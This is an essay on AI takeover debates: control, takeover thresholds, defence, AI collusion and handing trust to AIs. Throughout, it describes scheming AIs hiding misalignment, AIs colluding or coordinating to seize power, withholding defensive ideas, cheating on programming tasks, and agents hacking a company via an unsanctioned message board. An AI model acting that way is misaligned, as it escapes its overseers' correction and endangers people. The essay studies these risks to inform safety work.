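In a review on X, the philosopher William MacAskill complained that the book skips the period he considers crucial, between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. In that period, people could set huge numbers of AIs to work on aligning the next generation. He would first ask whether people can align or control an AI slightly below human level, then whether they and that AI can do the same for a human-level one, and so on. He rejects the idea that gradual progress has little value merely because there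 is still only one try at strong superintelligence. He also argues that an imperfectly aligned AI could be safe if it were risk-averse.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered him in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He responds to the idea of a gradual ascent by repeating the book's argument about Before and After, but his example is a general who gets one new soldier a day instead of the growing dragon. Bensinger expects humans, and AIs below the superhuman level, to make basically no progress on alignment in a race, because they would need a new and deep understanding of intelligence, and an AI able to supply it would probably be too capable to trust. He also doesn't find an AI's dislike of risk reassuring, because humans left in charge might build a less cautious rival, which can make leaving them in charge the riskier choice for the AI.

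Bensinger also points out that the book is often misread as calling present alignment work irrelevant, when it calls that work insufficient. MacAskill asked in reply how anyone could be so confident that it is insufficient, since the work will include whatever people achieve with help from near-human AIs and in any extra time gained through control measures or deals with misaligned AIs. He has put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1–10%. His best guess is that full automation of AI research would fit three to five years of progress into one, though he gives a 10–20% probability to a much larger acceleration. Bensinger had supposed that MacAskill was calling for a race. MacAskill denied this and said he favoured many measures at once, including ways to slow such an acceleration.

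However, MacAskill's plan to advance one generation at a time has a weakness. If a generation of AI with a hidden flaw helps to align the next, it may pass the flaw on, and every later generation would then inherit it.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research says in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hardly discusses one of its main assumptions, that differences between today's world and the one that builds superintelligence will not change the outcome. By then, researchers may have much more experience of getting AIs to do things. That experience can save people only if misaligned AIs fail visibly while people can still recover, and if the lessons from those failures still hold for AIs that could take over. If, for example, the first condition has an 80% chance of being true, and the second has a 70% chance given the first, the chance of both is 56%.

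Researchers may learn little about other schemers from the ones they catch, because those were easy to catch. Suppose AIs above a certain level of capability can reliably hide their scheming, and AIs at a somewhat higher level can take over. Researchers will then catch schemers only from below the first level. They would learn more from schemers just below that level, but would miss many of them. If a new training method made the signs of scheming disappear, researchers couldn't be sure whether it had removed the scheming or made it slightly harder to see.

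## The view that no AI need ever become able to take over

The argument so far has assumed that some later AI will be able to take over, which is why how much people learn from weaker AIs is so important. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith doubts that any single AI has to become able to do so. But several AIs might be able to take over together even if none could alone, and he thinks that would be harder to prevent.

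### Four kinds of takeover ability

Carlsmith divides takeover ability into four kinds, which differ in how many AIs must turn against humanity, whether those AIs must work together, and how close together in time they must act.

| Kind | Definition | What must happen for disaster | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral advantage | One AI could take over without help from any other AI | That AI tries | Plausibly avoidable, if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
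| Coordination advantage | A group of AIs would win if they worked together, and they are able to do so | All of them try, and they coordinate | Harder to avoid, and likely to arise eventually if development continues unabated |
| Short-term correlation advantage | Nearly all humans would lose power if a group of AIs all sought it within a short period, even without coordinating | All of them seek power within that period | Harder still, because cutting off contact between AIs does not prevent it |
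| Long-term correlation advantage | The same, but over a long period | All of them seek power at some time in that period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

None of the four covers a gradual loss of control in which no AI ever takes over.

Carlsmith illustrates the correlation advantages with two AIs that escape in different countries and start gathering power without knowing about each other. If the escapes come six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins, but if they come a few days apart, people face both at once. Enough such escapes could leave humans with no power even if the AIs never worked together and perhaps fought each other. A long-term correlation advantage is the more worrying kind, because loosely connected failures would then be enough for disaster, but it is also easier to prevent.

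Many AIs are very unlikely to seek power at exactly the same moment by chance. They are more likely to do so within the same few weeks, because one event can change what all of them stand to gain. A war, a natural disaster or a visible rebellion by one AI could make any attempt more likely to succeed. Other AIs might join a rebellion without having communicated beforehand, either because they fear their own position will get worse once people have caught the first AI or because they hope for a share of the gains.

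All of this depends on what counts as one AI. Carlsmith tends to treat many running copies as a single agent if they have a common origin and work towards the same outcome in the world. This includes updated versions that keep the same goals, and new AIs that the old ones train to share those goals. It excludes AIs from different companies that happen to have the same goal, and copies that each care only about their own fate. He compares this with cloning, where a selfish person has no reason to think of a clone as himself, but an altruist and her clone would work towards the same thing.

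If copies of a model that share a goal count as one agent, a model used by ten thousand firms could be a single agent working in all of them. That agent might then have a unilateral advantage in a market that looked diverse. Regulators can find out which company made a model much more easily than whether its copies share a goal, so the cautious course is to count all the copies as one agent.

### Why other AIs would do much of the defending

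Carlsmith's reasoning about single AIs and groups can go into four steps:

1. If power stays spread out and defences keep improving, no single AI could take over.
2. Once some AI is powerful enough, the only way to stop it from being able to take over may be to have other powerful AIs oppose it.
3. Those AIs and the one they oppose may together be stronger than everything else in the world.
4. If they can also coordinate, they have a coordination advantage, and humanity depends on their choosing not to use it.

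The second step is plausible because people may be unable to do the defending themselves. Stopping a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent security system, and a country facing an AI-run army might need one of its own. Carlsmith thinks the step is likely to hold if development continues unabated, but he lists several ways it could be false. AI systems that are not agents, meaning they do not pursue goals of their own, could do some of the defending. So could ordinary tools whose properties people can verify, and humans, perhaps with enhanced abilities. Some kinds of defence may also be much easier than the attacks they stop.

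The fourth step depends on whether the AIs can coordinate. AIs that check one another's work may have no private way to arrange a rebellion, in which case they lack a coordination advantage even if they would win by acting together. Carlsmith thinks that coordination between AIs is under-researched, and that preventing it could be an important line of defence while AIs are only somewhat superhuman. He expects this to be difficult with highly superintelligent AIs, particularly when people can't understand what they are doing.

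His claim is therefore weaker than the claim that humanity can avoid every critical try. The way people prevent the first critical try with a single AI might bring about one with a group of AIs.

### An invented example

Suppose a world has ten AIs of different origins, each with a strength of 10, while humans and the tools they can verify have a combined strength of 40. "Strength" stands for whatever decides a conflict, such as money, weapons and computing power. If one AI rebels, it loses, because it has 10 against 130. Seven rebels would only match the rest, at 70 against 70, so it would take at least eight to outweigh them.

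Now suppose people hand more of their work to other systems they can't verify, and the human share falls to 10. One rebel still faces 100 and has no chance, but six rebels could now win, with 60 against 50. Losing human strength greatly increases the danger from a group, though it barely changes the danger from a single AI. If the human share instead rose to 100, all ten AIs together would only equal it.

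The result also depends on how easy attack is compared with defence. With the human share back at 40, five rebels would be enough if each unit of attack could overcome two of defence, but all ten would have to rebel if each unit of defence could hold off two of attack.

Failures can add up without any plan. If one AI goes wrong every two weeks, and people need four weeks to contain and fix it, two are loose at any time. If that takes 16 weeks, eight are loose, as many as a successful rebellion needs. The number loose is the failure rate multiplied by how long each failure lasts, so halving the recovery time reduces it as much as halving the failure rate.

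Real failures would come at irregular intervals. If they came at random, still averaging one every two weeks with four weeks to contain each, eight or more AIs would be loose at once about every eleven years. Six or more would be loose about once a year, which would be disastrous in the world where the human share had fallen to 10. These figures assume that failures are independent, but a war or a visible rebellion would make them cluster. AIs that go wrong separately may interfere with each other, which helps the defenders, but each failure also leaves fewer AIs to contain the others.

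The view would hold only if people spread power among AIs of different origins, kept any one of them from gaining a large lead, and made defence keep pace with attack. They would also have to limit what AIs can arrange among themselves, recover quickly from each failure, and keep some defences that don't rely on any untrusted agent.

### Whether defence can keep pace

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued that defence can keep pace. He was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its bad ending, misaligned AIs win the trust of companies and governments, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's reply with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

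Buterin doubts that AI will advance as fast as the scenario describes, but he accepts that pace for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in the scenario while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though it includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he says, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

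He gives rough numbers for disease. Cleaner indoor air might cut transmission 4-fold, telling people as soon as they are infected might cut it 3-fold, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A patient who would have infected 15 people would then infect fewer than one on average, and the disease would die out. These factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures work independently and that nearly everyone has them, but the example shows how several partial defences can combine into a strong one.

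Buterin is also optimistic about computer security. An AI that finds flaws in software helps attackers if only they have it, but developers who also have it can find the flaws before release. He wants people to have their own AIs that warn them when very persuasive AIs try to manipulate them. Giving these to everyone in time would be hard, so he would settle at first for giving them to politicians, officials and others who make the most important decisions.

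He argues that even imperfect defences could deter an AI that already has a powerful position, because it might be unwilling to risk that position on an attack with a good chance of partly failing. He does not promise that humans would win a war cleanly, and he names three preconditions. Local authorities that the leading AI does not control must run physical security. The leading AI must be unable to disable everyone's computer defences at once. It also must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

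Kokotajlo accepts that such measures could prevent a quick, total victory by the AI, and he suspects that real events would be messier than his scenario. But he doesn't think the measures would be enough to win the war. France might have a power grid that no AI could hack and still lose to a robot army that an AI had built with the industry of the United States and China.

They also disagree about what kind of defence to build. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" (make the world less vulnerable) than hunt down the wolves. He fears that a central authority with enough surveillance to hunt them would itself be worth capturing for a powerful AI. Kokotajlo prefers armour where it is practical, but points out that societies deal with murder by pursuing murderers because they can't make everyone impossible to kill. He thinks superintelligence is similar, so although weaker AIs might be misaligned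 without disaster, the most powerful ones must not be.

In a comment under Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky asks why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of the delusions chatbots can encourage, if defensive AI should always stay ahead. His example shows that a defence can be missing even when nobody is much ahead in technology. It doesn't show that people couldn't have built one, and Buterin proposes that they put far more effort into defence before they need it. That would take time, and both Buterin and Kokotajlo think defence has a better chance if superintelligence arrives later.

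### Leads and shared origins

Buterin said in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that if all AIs grow exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, an AI that is slightly ahead gets further ahead. He said the worst case is a sudden jump, such as a discovery that multiplies available computing power by 100, because whoever makes it first can use it to find the other improvements before anyone else.

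The ratios stay fixed only if every AI grows at the same rate. In the invented world of ten AIs, suppose one doubles its strength every six months while everything else, including human strength, doubles every year. That AI starts with a thirteenth of the strength that would oppose it and matches it after about 3.7 years. People might see this coming and respond. But if the same AI's strength jumped a hundredfold, from 10 to 1,000, it would exceed the opposing strength of 130 before anyone could respond.

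Many people who expect gradual progress think developers can choose to avoid such jumps. Soares wrote in 2022 that he expected some team's AI to master fields such as physics and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. Gradualists answer that an AI could do this only if it were far ahead of the AIs already in use. Otherwise, those AIs would notice and stop it. Under the gradualists' approach, developers would test each new model before building a much stronger one, give it fewer resources than its predecessors have, and use the predecessors to monitor it. If the new model turned out to be misaligned, it would be too weak to take over, and its developers could try again.

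In the invented world, a new AI that used resources 20% better than the others but had only a tenth as many would have a strength of 1.2. Critics reply that this calculation counts the older AIs on the human side, with no reason given for why they would stay there. They think the outcome depends on whether the new AI is better at strategy than humanity. If it is, it can take over the weaker AIs and use them as resources, just as people had been doing. The new AI would need seven of the ten older AIs on its side. It might deceive or hack them, or they might have wanted to rebel anyway.

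A small lead therefore protects people only if the other AIs can resist the newcomer and want to. Repeating the procedure doesn't guarantee this. If each AI is 10% more capable than the last, after 25 generations the newest is more than ten times as capable as the first, and people at the start of the chain would depend on every AI along it to judge its successor honestly. Companies might also go too fast for the plan to work, and its supporters agree that competition could make them hurry. Some supporters claim only that the plan might keep the risk of doom below 25%, not below 1%.

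Kokotajlo and the researcher Tom Davidson disagree, in the exchange under Kokotajlo's post, about how large a lead would be too large. Kokotajlo fears that a misaligned superintelligence with a six-month lead would defeat its rivals' aligned AIs. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects that aligning an AI would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thinks a six-month delay could be acceptable, because taking over and building physical defences would both take years.

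They may be measuring different things. If AI research ran at five times its present pace, six months would bring two and a half years of software progress, and a rival that far behind might be helpless against hacking. But putting filters into a million buildings or constructing a robot army would still take a long time. A six-month lead could therefore decide a conflict fought through computers but matter much less in one that depended on factories, unless the leader first won through computers and used that victory to take the factories.

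Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for one company or government to gain control of everything. But if all those parties used the same model, there would still be a single agent in Carlsmith's sense. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, argues that even hundreds or thousands of leading AI companies would be training their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so the AIs might share the same faults.

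### Keeping AIs from acting together

The engineer Eric Drexler rejects the assumption that superintelligent AIs would inevitably collude against people. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single mind with its own goals. He develops the point about collusion in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he argues that people could safely use very capable AIs without trusting any of them.

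This approach would divide large tasks as a human organisation does. For example, several AIs would compete to write plans for a new power grid and criticise one another's proposals. People would choose a plan with advice from AIs that compete to find problems in it. Specialised AIs would then carry out the steps, while others would check budgets and milestones and report to the people in charge. Each AI could be superhuman at its part without controlling the whole project.

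Drexler thinks collusion is easy among a few similar AIs that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. He thinks it is hard among many different AIs that have limited contact, make single decisions and know little about their wider situation, especially if one honest AI is enough to stop the plot. Ten critics are much better than one only if they differ. If each has a 30% chance of exposing a dishonest proposal and they decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 97%. If they are copies that all reach the same decision, the chance is still 30%.

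Drexler claims that some such arrangements could work. He is replying to people who dismiss all of them because they think superintelligent AIs would always collude, so one arrangement that fails does not refute him. However, people's safety would depend on the arrangements that companies actually use. Many of today's strongest models learn from largely the same text, companies run enormous numbers of copies of them, and much of their commercial value comes from connecting them to the internet. Drexler answers that copies suit only some roles, and that designers can use different systems where independence matters.

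Yudkowsky expects superintelligences with different goals to bargain with each other and leave humanity out. He accepts that some weaker AIs might fail to cooperate with each other, but asks what people could do with those AIs that would stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later.

Drexler's answer is to prepare for stronger AI using AIs that he would trust only within a divided organisation. They could help design defences, look for weaknesses in them and plan against hostile strategies. People could put the defences in place before any stronger AI arrived and limit the resources it could obtain, so that its plans would have little effect. This connects his argument to Buterin's, and both have the same weakness, since people must finish the defences in time. Preventing collusion could therefore be valuable even if it worked for only a few years.

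Experiments on collusion have so far involved much smaller stakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have shown in simulation that AI agents built on language models can settle on prices above the competitive level. This can happen without anyone telling the agents to collude, and sometimes without any communication that an observer could detect. The finding doesn't contradict Drexler, who would expect collusion in a market where sellers meet repeatedly and can see one another's prices. But it is still a problem for his proposal, because AIs doing ordinary commercial work will often be in similar conditions.

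*Institutional AI* (2026) supports the view that securing agents one at a time does not address threats that arise from their interaction. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests adapting the methods of human market regulators, including independent overseers that look for suspicious patterns in results as well as in messages. Watching results is useful because AIs may collude without exchanging messages, but it is less useful against a single, final rebellion because the first suspicious result might be the takeover itself.

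People might also compete for the AIs' cooperation. Davidson asks why misaligned AIs would make deals only with each other, when one of them could side with humans and inform on the rest. Humans can use laws and courts to make their promises believable, while an AI plotting to seize power is openly planning to break the rules, so its partners have reason to distrust it. An AI that cares little about gains beyond a certain amount might not ask for much.

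The researcher Lukas Finnveden favours offering such deals but doesn't expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. He thinks people are unlikely to make a credible offer of a large share of all future resources, which an ambitious AI might demand. The AIs could also try to ensure that each kept some bargaining power after a takeover, so they wouldn't have to rely on promises. And if two capable AIs accused each other of plotting, people might eventually be unable to tell which was right. Davidson concedes that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at pursuing useful deals while humans might not, but he still thinks people could find good evidence against some plotters.

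### Defences that rely on no untrusted agent

Demski's main objection to Buterin is that in *AI 2027*, AIs would produce the defensive technology, and all the best AIs belong to one coalition. They could fail to invent a defence that would block a takeover, or build a poor version of it. Kokotajlo thinks they could do this without arousing much suspicion, for example by funding many impressive defensive projects but leaving out the few that would work. People would disagree about whether the omissions meant anything.

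Davidson suggests that a company could check whether an AI is holding back good ideas by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and having human experts make their own list separately. If the experts came up with an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it not to. He doubts that a company would go to this trouble. The check also works only for ideas that human experts can think of and evaluate, so it would become less useful as AIs became more capable than the experts.

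This gives simple defences a value beyond their strength. Engineers can test whether an air filter removes particles without trusting the AI that designed it, and the filter has no goals of its own. Buterin similarly wants manufacturers to design critical computer hardware so that people can verify it. Much of what people count as their own strength may fail such a test. In the world of ten AIs, suppose humans believed they had a strength of 40, but 30 of it came from equipment that the AIs had designed and could disable. In a conflict, people would have only 10, so six rebels could defeat them instead of the expected eight.

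## The view that control can hold until trust is justified

Defences that people can check for themselves may be enough against weaker AIs, but they are unlikely to hold against every AI that companies might one day build. Advocates of AI control hope to use weaker AIs, while safeguards can still contain them, to prepare for AIs too capable for any safeguards.

### Useful before uncontrollable

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris advocated this strategy in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, written when GPT-4 was among the strongest models. They argue that if a company works on both control and alignment, a scheming AI can cause a catastrophe only if both have failed.

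Greenblatt and Shlegeris's argument depends on the order in which three properties appear as AIs become more capable. An AI is very dangerous if it could cause an existential catastrophe when nobody takes countermeasures. It is "transformatively useful" if it could greatly reduce the risk from later AIs, probably by greatly speeding up research, perhaps 30-fold. It is uncontrollable if no practical safeguards would reliably stop it. They expect danger and usefulness to appear at about the same point, because an AI that can plan, program and do research well enough to help with alignment could also use those skills to survive on its own and gather power. But they think uncontrollable AIs will come later, which would leave a period when people can use very capable AIs without having to trust them.

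They give two main reasons for expecting this period. First, control would probably fail against an AI vastly better than people at hacking, persuasion or manipulating research, but an AI that far ahead at everything would have become useful at an earlier, weaker stage. An AI might be far ahead in only one of these fields, but they think skill in them mostly rises with general ability unless developers train for it specially, though they admit that this rests on a few examples. Second, an AI without such extreme skills would be in a difficult position under careful control. It would know little about the safeguards and could not practise against them, so it might have to succeed at takeover on its own first critical try.

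It is also easier to measure what an AI can do than what it wants. If skilled testers try hard to make an AI defeat the safeguards and cannot, that is evidence of safety whether or not the AI is scheming. Greenblatt and Shlegeris discount such results, since the testers may miss something and the AI may hide its abilities. They would put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming AI at more like 5–20% even if tests indicated it was below 1%. If there were a 30% chance that the AI was scheming, the overall risk would be 1.5–6%.

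### Catching an AI in time

This strategy works if people catch a scheming AI before it causes a catastrophe, or if they never catch it but it never causes one. Greenblatt and Shlegeris count catching it as a success because they think that once people know an AI has serious hidden aims, they are much more likely to shut such systems down until somebody has a credible solution. This prediction about how companies and governments would behave could be wrong even if the safeguards worked perfectly.

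The standard also allows for much harm short of catastrophe. In August 2026, Redwood Research and METR published a joint investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. The agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Investigators could study the attack because it was survivable. If an AI needed only one day to do something irreversible, a delay of several days would be too late, so how quickly people must catch an AI depends on how much it could do in the meantime.

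Greenblatt and Shlegeris say that control will not work for arbitrarily powerful AIs. Control depends on human work and on weaker AIs that people have reason to trust, and these will eventually fall too far behind the strongest AI to keep it in check. Redwood Research would be much more pessimistic if even the weaker AIs were secretly colluding with the strongest one. Critics agree that control cannot last for ever, but think it could fail much sooner than its advocates expect.

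### What the time is for

If companies develop AI as fast as they can, Greenblatt and Shlegeris think the first uncontrollable AI could well arrive six months or a year after the first very useful one, which is probably too soon. They hope the leading companies would wait several years before building uncontrollable AI, and they expect other developers to become a large danger in one to three years. These companies could use AI labour to lengthen the delay, for example by making international agreements easier to enforce.

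They also argue that people may gain little by moving on to much stronger AIs during this time. Suppose it takes three months to set up the safeguards, and the research needed to make all earlier safety work obsolete would take 30 years without AI. An AI that speeds up research 30-fold finishes it in one year, for a total of 15 months. An AI that speeds it up 3,000-fold finishes in less than four days, but the set-up still takes three months. So an AI 100 times as fast makes the whole project only about five times as fast, and the faster AI may be far more dangerous.

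The most direct use of the time gained is safety research, including work on alignment, computer security and ways to detect dangerous AIs. People could also collect evidence of misalignment that could persuade companies and governments to change course. Optimists point out that safety research would not have to keep up with capabilities for ever. An alignment method that needs few extra resources and that every developer could adopt might be enough, and so might a demonstration of danger clear enough to bring about strict standards. But the AIs that speed up safety research can also speed up the development of more dangerous AIs, and companies have strong commercial reasons to use them for that.

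The most ambitious use of controlled AIs is to develop AIs that people can trust to align later generations. The strategy then changes from control to trust.

### AIs that align their successors

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, describes two ways to start a process like the one MacAskill proposes, in which each AI aligns a slightly more capable successor.

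In one version of this view, the first AIs are as trustworthy as the best people and would not abuse even unlimited power. Many of them could work at once, much faster than humans. Ten thousand AI researchers working at ten times human speed would do more than 8,000 researcher-years of work in a month.

Another version requires much less at the start. The first AI only has to follow instructions reliably on research tasks that would take a human expert up to 12 months. Developers ask it to build an AI that is reliable on 24-month tasks, and that AI then builds one that is also reliable in other fields, such as diplomacy. This works only if building the 24-month AI would itself take a human expert no more than 12 months. That may be possible, since many copies of the weaker AI working together could judge work that a single copy could not.

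The chain could fail at its first step, because an AI that can do a year's research may already be scheming. A reader of the essay objected that its more demanding version starts by assuming that somebody has solved alignment. The version with 12-month tasks assumes less, but its AIs still have to follow instructions honestly on research that people find hard to check. The same reader noted that Claude, Anthropic's model, still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, which are far easier to check. Developers may also reward work that only looks right. In an early experiment, human judges thought a simulated hand was holding a ball when it had only created an optical illusion. People could likewise accept a flawed argument that an alignment plan will work.

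The essay argues that people would not have to check the later work themselves, because a slightly weaker AI would do it. They would not need to know how to oversee a superintelligence as long as the AI overseeing it was trustworthy. People would still have to trust the early generations, however, and Yudkowsky and Soares, like Bensinger, doubt that people could trust an AI able to solve alignment. The essay responds that solving alignment might not require an AI more capable than humanity's geniuses. AIs capable of year-long research tasks might be enough, particularly if thousands of them worked together.

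Whether the chain improves or decays depends on whether each generation corrects more flaws than it adds. Suppose the first AI has one unit of misalignment, each new generation adds one more, and disaster follows if the total exceeds five. If each generation also removes half of what it inherits, misalignment rises towards two and stays there. If it removes only a tenth, misalignment passes five in the sixth successor, even though each AI looks only slightly worse than the last. Real misalignment has no such units, but the example shows why an imperfect AI might be good enough to start with, and why the chain might still become dangerous if later generations correct too little.

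The source of faster progress also matters. If AI research accelerates mainly because there are more AIs of about human ability, people can put huge numbers of them to work before having to align anything much stronger.

### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

This plan includes a *trust handoff*, the point when people start relying on the AIs' motives instead of safeguards. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from March 2026, Kokotajlo distinguishes this from a *decision handoff*, in which AIs make the important choices, either officially or in practice.

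His small-scale examples come from programming. A programmer hands over trust if she lets Claude write code in which it could hide a security flaw without her noticing. She also hands over decisions if she lets it choose how to design the program and approves almost anything it suggests. His large-scale example is a child king whose grand vizier runs the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but someone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour would do better to study the vizier.

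The two handoffs can happen months apart. Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* places the trust handoff around September 2027, when a company asks its AI to design and align a more capable successor, even though the company could not stop the AI from betraying it. Politicians and chief executives keep giving orders for months, and the AIs obey. In the more hopeful ending, AIs are making nearly all the most important decisions by July 2028. A human committee still has to approve these decisions but has learned that its objections only waste time.

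People may also have good reason to trust an AI but not to let it decide everything. A charity's board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it or refuse to leave if dismissed, and still not hire her because she takes more risks than it wants. Likewise, an AI could be too honest to seize power but have long-term aims that people would regret following.

At a trust handoff, AIs could win if they tried, so the first large handoff is a first critical try. Control can delay that point and give people time to prepare for it, but cannot remove it. The point could also come early, without anyone choosing it, if a company's safeguards are weaker than the company believes.

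Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine an arrangement in which AIs eventually make the big decisions but watch one another so well that they could never take over. One reader thought the idea of handing over trust was too imprecise to treat as an event. The reader noted that a company's employees could destroy it if they all tried, but nobody would normally say that its shareholders had handed over trust. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight there is, and whether power lies with one AI or many. Kokotajlo liked the comparison and said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms. He had already described handoffs as a matter of degree, ranging from trust in a single AI to trust that many different AIs won't all collude.

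He expects powerful people to hand over trust too early, while the AIs may still be scheming, and to hand over decisions too late, when human approval mostly slows things down. For a time, AIs might then be able to take over the world but lack the authority to solve its problems. Greenblatt replied that handing over trust could be right despite a serious chance that the AIs were scheming, if the alternatives were worse. Kokotajlo, who had also allowed for such cases, urged him not to make this seem normal.

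### Making the handoff safer

Greenblatt develops his view in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). He defines full deference as letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, dealing with outside dangers and choosing a strategy. People would defer because control eventually becomes infeasible and AIs would work too fast for humans to keep up. Greenblatt would much prefer to have more time, but he mainly considers what a company should do without it.

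He mainly recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, and probably no more capable than top human experts. He thinks weaker AIs are less likely to be scheming and easier to oversee. They might still run more than 30 times as fast as people, and they could decide for themselves whether a more capable AI was worth the risk.

Besides accepting correction and shutdown from a designated group of people, the AIs would need to make an honest effort on work that nobody can check. They would also need sound judgement, because an AI with no desire for power could still cause a disaster by building a stronger successor too soon. Greenblatt suggests that the AIs should be at least as good as a diverse group of fairly virtuous safety researchers. He does not require them all to agree, because human experts whose judgement he respects disagree a great deal.

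He hopes the first such AIs would be in what he calls a "Basin of Good Deference", where each generation makes the next better aligned and wiser. He is fairly confident that something like this exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach. Staying in it would take effort that a rival could instead put into making its AIs more capable. With a good start, he guesses the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only a small or moderate lead, such as a month.

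That estimate assumes the AIs aren't scheming, a problem Greenblatt mostly sets aside in this essay. If there were a 20% chance that the AIs were scheming, and handing over to schemers always ended badly, the chance of success would fall from 90% to 72%. He thinks most of the remaining risk would come from schemers for a careful company with months to prepare.

If people planned to rely on the AIs for five months, a one-month trial project could give them some evidence about whether that was safe. They would be extrapolating over time by a factor of only five. But at 50 times human speed, the AIs would do about four years of work in that month, and people might need years to judge whether that much difficult research was any good. The trial also could not include the most dangerous decisions the AIs would face afterwards.

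The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan that Greenblatt helped to write for a responsible company one to twelve months ahead of its rivals. The company would develop AIs until they were just capable enough to take over safety work. It would then pause and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy, leaving some for the AIs to use. If alignment looked too hard, the company might stop and let its rivals overtake it, or it might try to create digital copies of human minds, which could take three to five years even with a huge investment and help from powerful AIs. The plan is meant to make the best of a bad situation, and its writers say a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably its most likely outcome.

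AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments slow AI development. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### The case for an early handoff

Some who build on Greenblatt's work have tried to quantify the choice. Suppose a rival is three months away from a runaway improvement in AI software, and making the world safe first would take 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress at the present pace. That is 100 to 500 times the time available.

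AIs might cover the gap if people let them work freely. They could think 50 times as fast as humans. Expanding the workforce from 1,000 to 100,000 might multiply the pace of work by only another 10 to 20, because extra researchers bring diminishing returns, and working around the clock might triple it. Together, these gains would make the AIs 1,500 to 3,000 times as fast. If people had to understand and check everything, the gain might be only about tenfold. Three months would then produce two and a half years of progress, a tenth of the lowest estimate. On these figures, the company must either hand over or leave most of the work undone.

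Under the proposal, the company would hand off to relatively weak AIs, because they are less likely to hide scheming successfully, and would do so soon, to give them time to do the work. If the company waits too long, its current AIs may no longer be able to finish in time. It may then train stronger ones, which would use up more of its lead.

However, the speed-up is easy to overestimate. If just 1% of a 25-year programme consisted of experiments that could not go faster, those experiments alone would take three months. The conclusion also depends on the deadline. With three years instead of three months, the lower estimate would need a speed-up of only about eight times, which people might achieve while still checking the work. The higher estimate would need about 42 times.

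Whether waiting helps depends on how it changes two risks. Suppose a company could cut the chance of a disaster caused by scheming AIs from 20% to 15% by testing for two more months. It should wait if the delay would raise the chance of a disaster caused by a rival from 10% to 12%, but not if that chance would rise to 25%. Nobody knows these numbers, and a company in a race is tempted to choose ones that favour speed.

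Adding up the risks also leaves out the chances a company keeps by waiting, such as a government agreement or a serious setback for the rival in the next few months. A handoff that fails this month removes those chances. The case also assumes a company willing to slow down when its AIs look unsafe. A less careful company might use the argument for an early handoff without doing the work that was supposed to make the handoff safe.

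### Whether a handoff could be reversed

Handing decisions to AIs is easier to reverse than a trust handoff. If AIs run a company's research but remain willing to obey, its managers can start making the decisions again. After a trust handoff, the AIs could refuse, so people can reverse it only if the AIs cooperate or people find some weakness in the AIs' position. Redwood Research notes that people would be more likely to recover from a mistake with weaker AIs, but does not consider this a promising hope.

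People could therefore rely on a reversal only when they need it less, because aligned AIs would return power when asked but schemers would keep it. A reversal could still be valuable if the AIs were honest but bad at the job, or if they discovered that their successors were becoming less reliable. Greenblatt would have the AIs keep checking how well the arrangement was working and bring people back in if that was better than the alternatives. But he adds that if AIs had already become better than people at repairing such problems, it might be safer to let them continue.

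Some writers expect AIs to hand decisions back to people voluntarily. Aligned AIs might be alarmed by the pace of progress and better than people at negotiating a slowdown, which would reduce the need for decisions at AI speed. People could take decisions back only if they had kept the institutions that used to make them.

People would also have to keep the skills to govern without AI. Officials who spend years approving an AI's proposals may still sound competent after losing the ability to draw up a plan, make choices under pressure and carry the plan out. The better the AIs perform, the less likely anyone is to notice. Governments could keep in practice by making some real decisions without AI, as airline pilots do by flying some landings by hand, though this would look wasteful while the AIs were doing well. Even skilled officials would need time to understand what the AIs had built.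 If the AIs had done 20 years' work in a few months and a rival was still close behind, people might regain their authority but have too little time to use it.

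## The view that options stay open only if development is slowed or stopped

The case for an early handoff assumes that a company has months rather than years to prepare. Advocates of capability restraint want to extend that time. People would not have to trust an AI's motives or defeat it if they never built one that could take over, or if they approached that point slowly enough to stop before reaching it.

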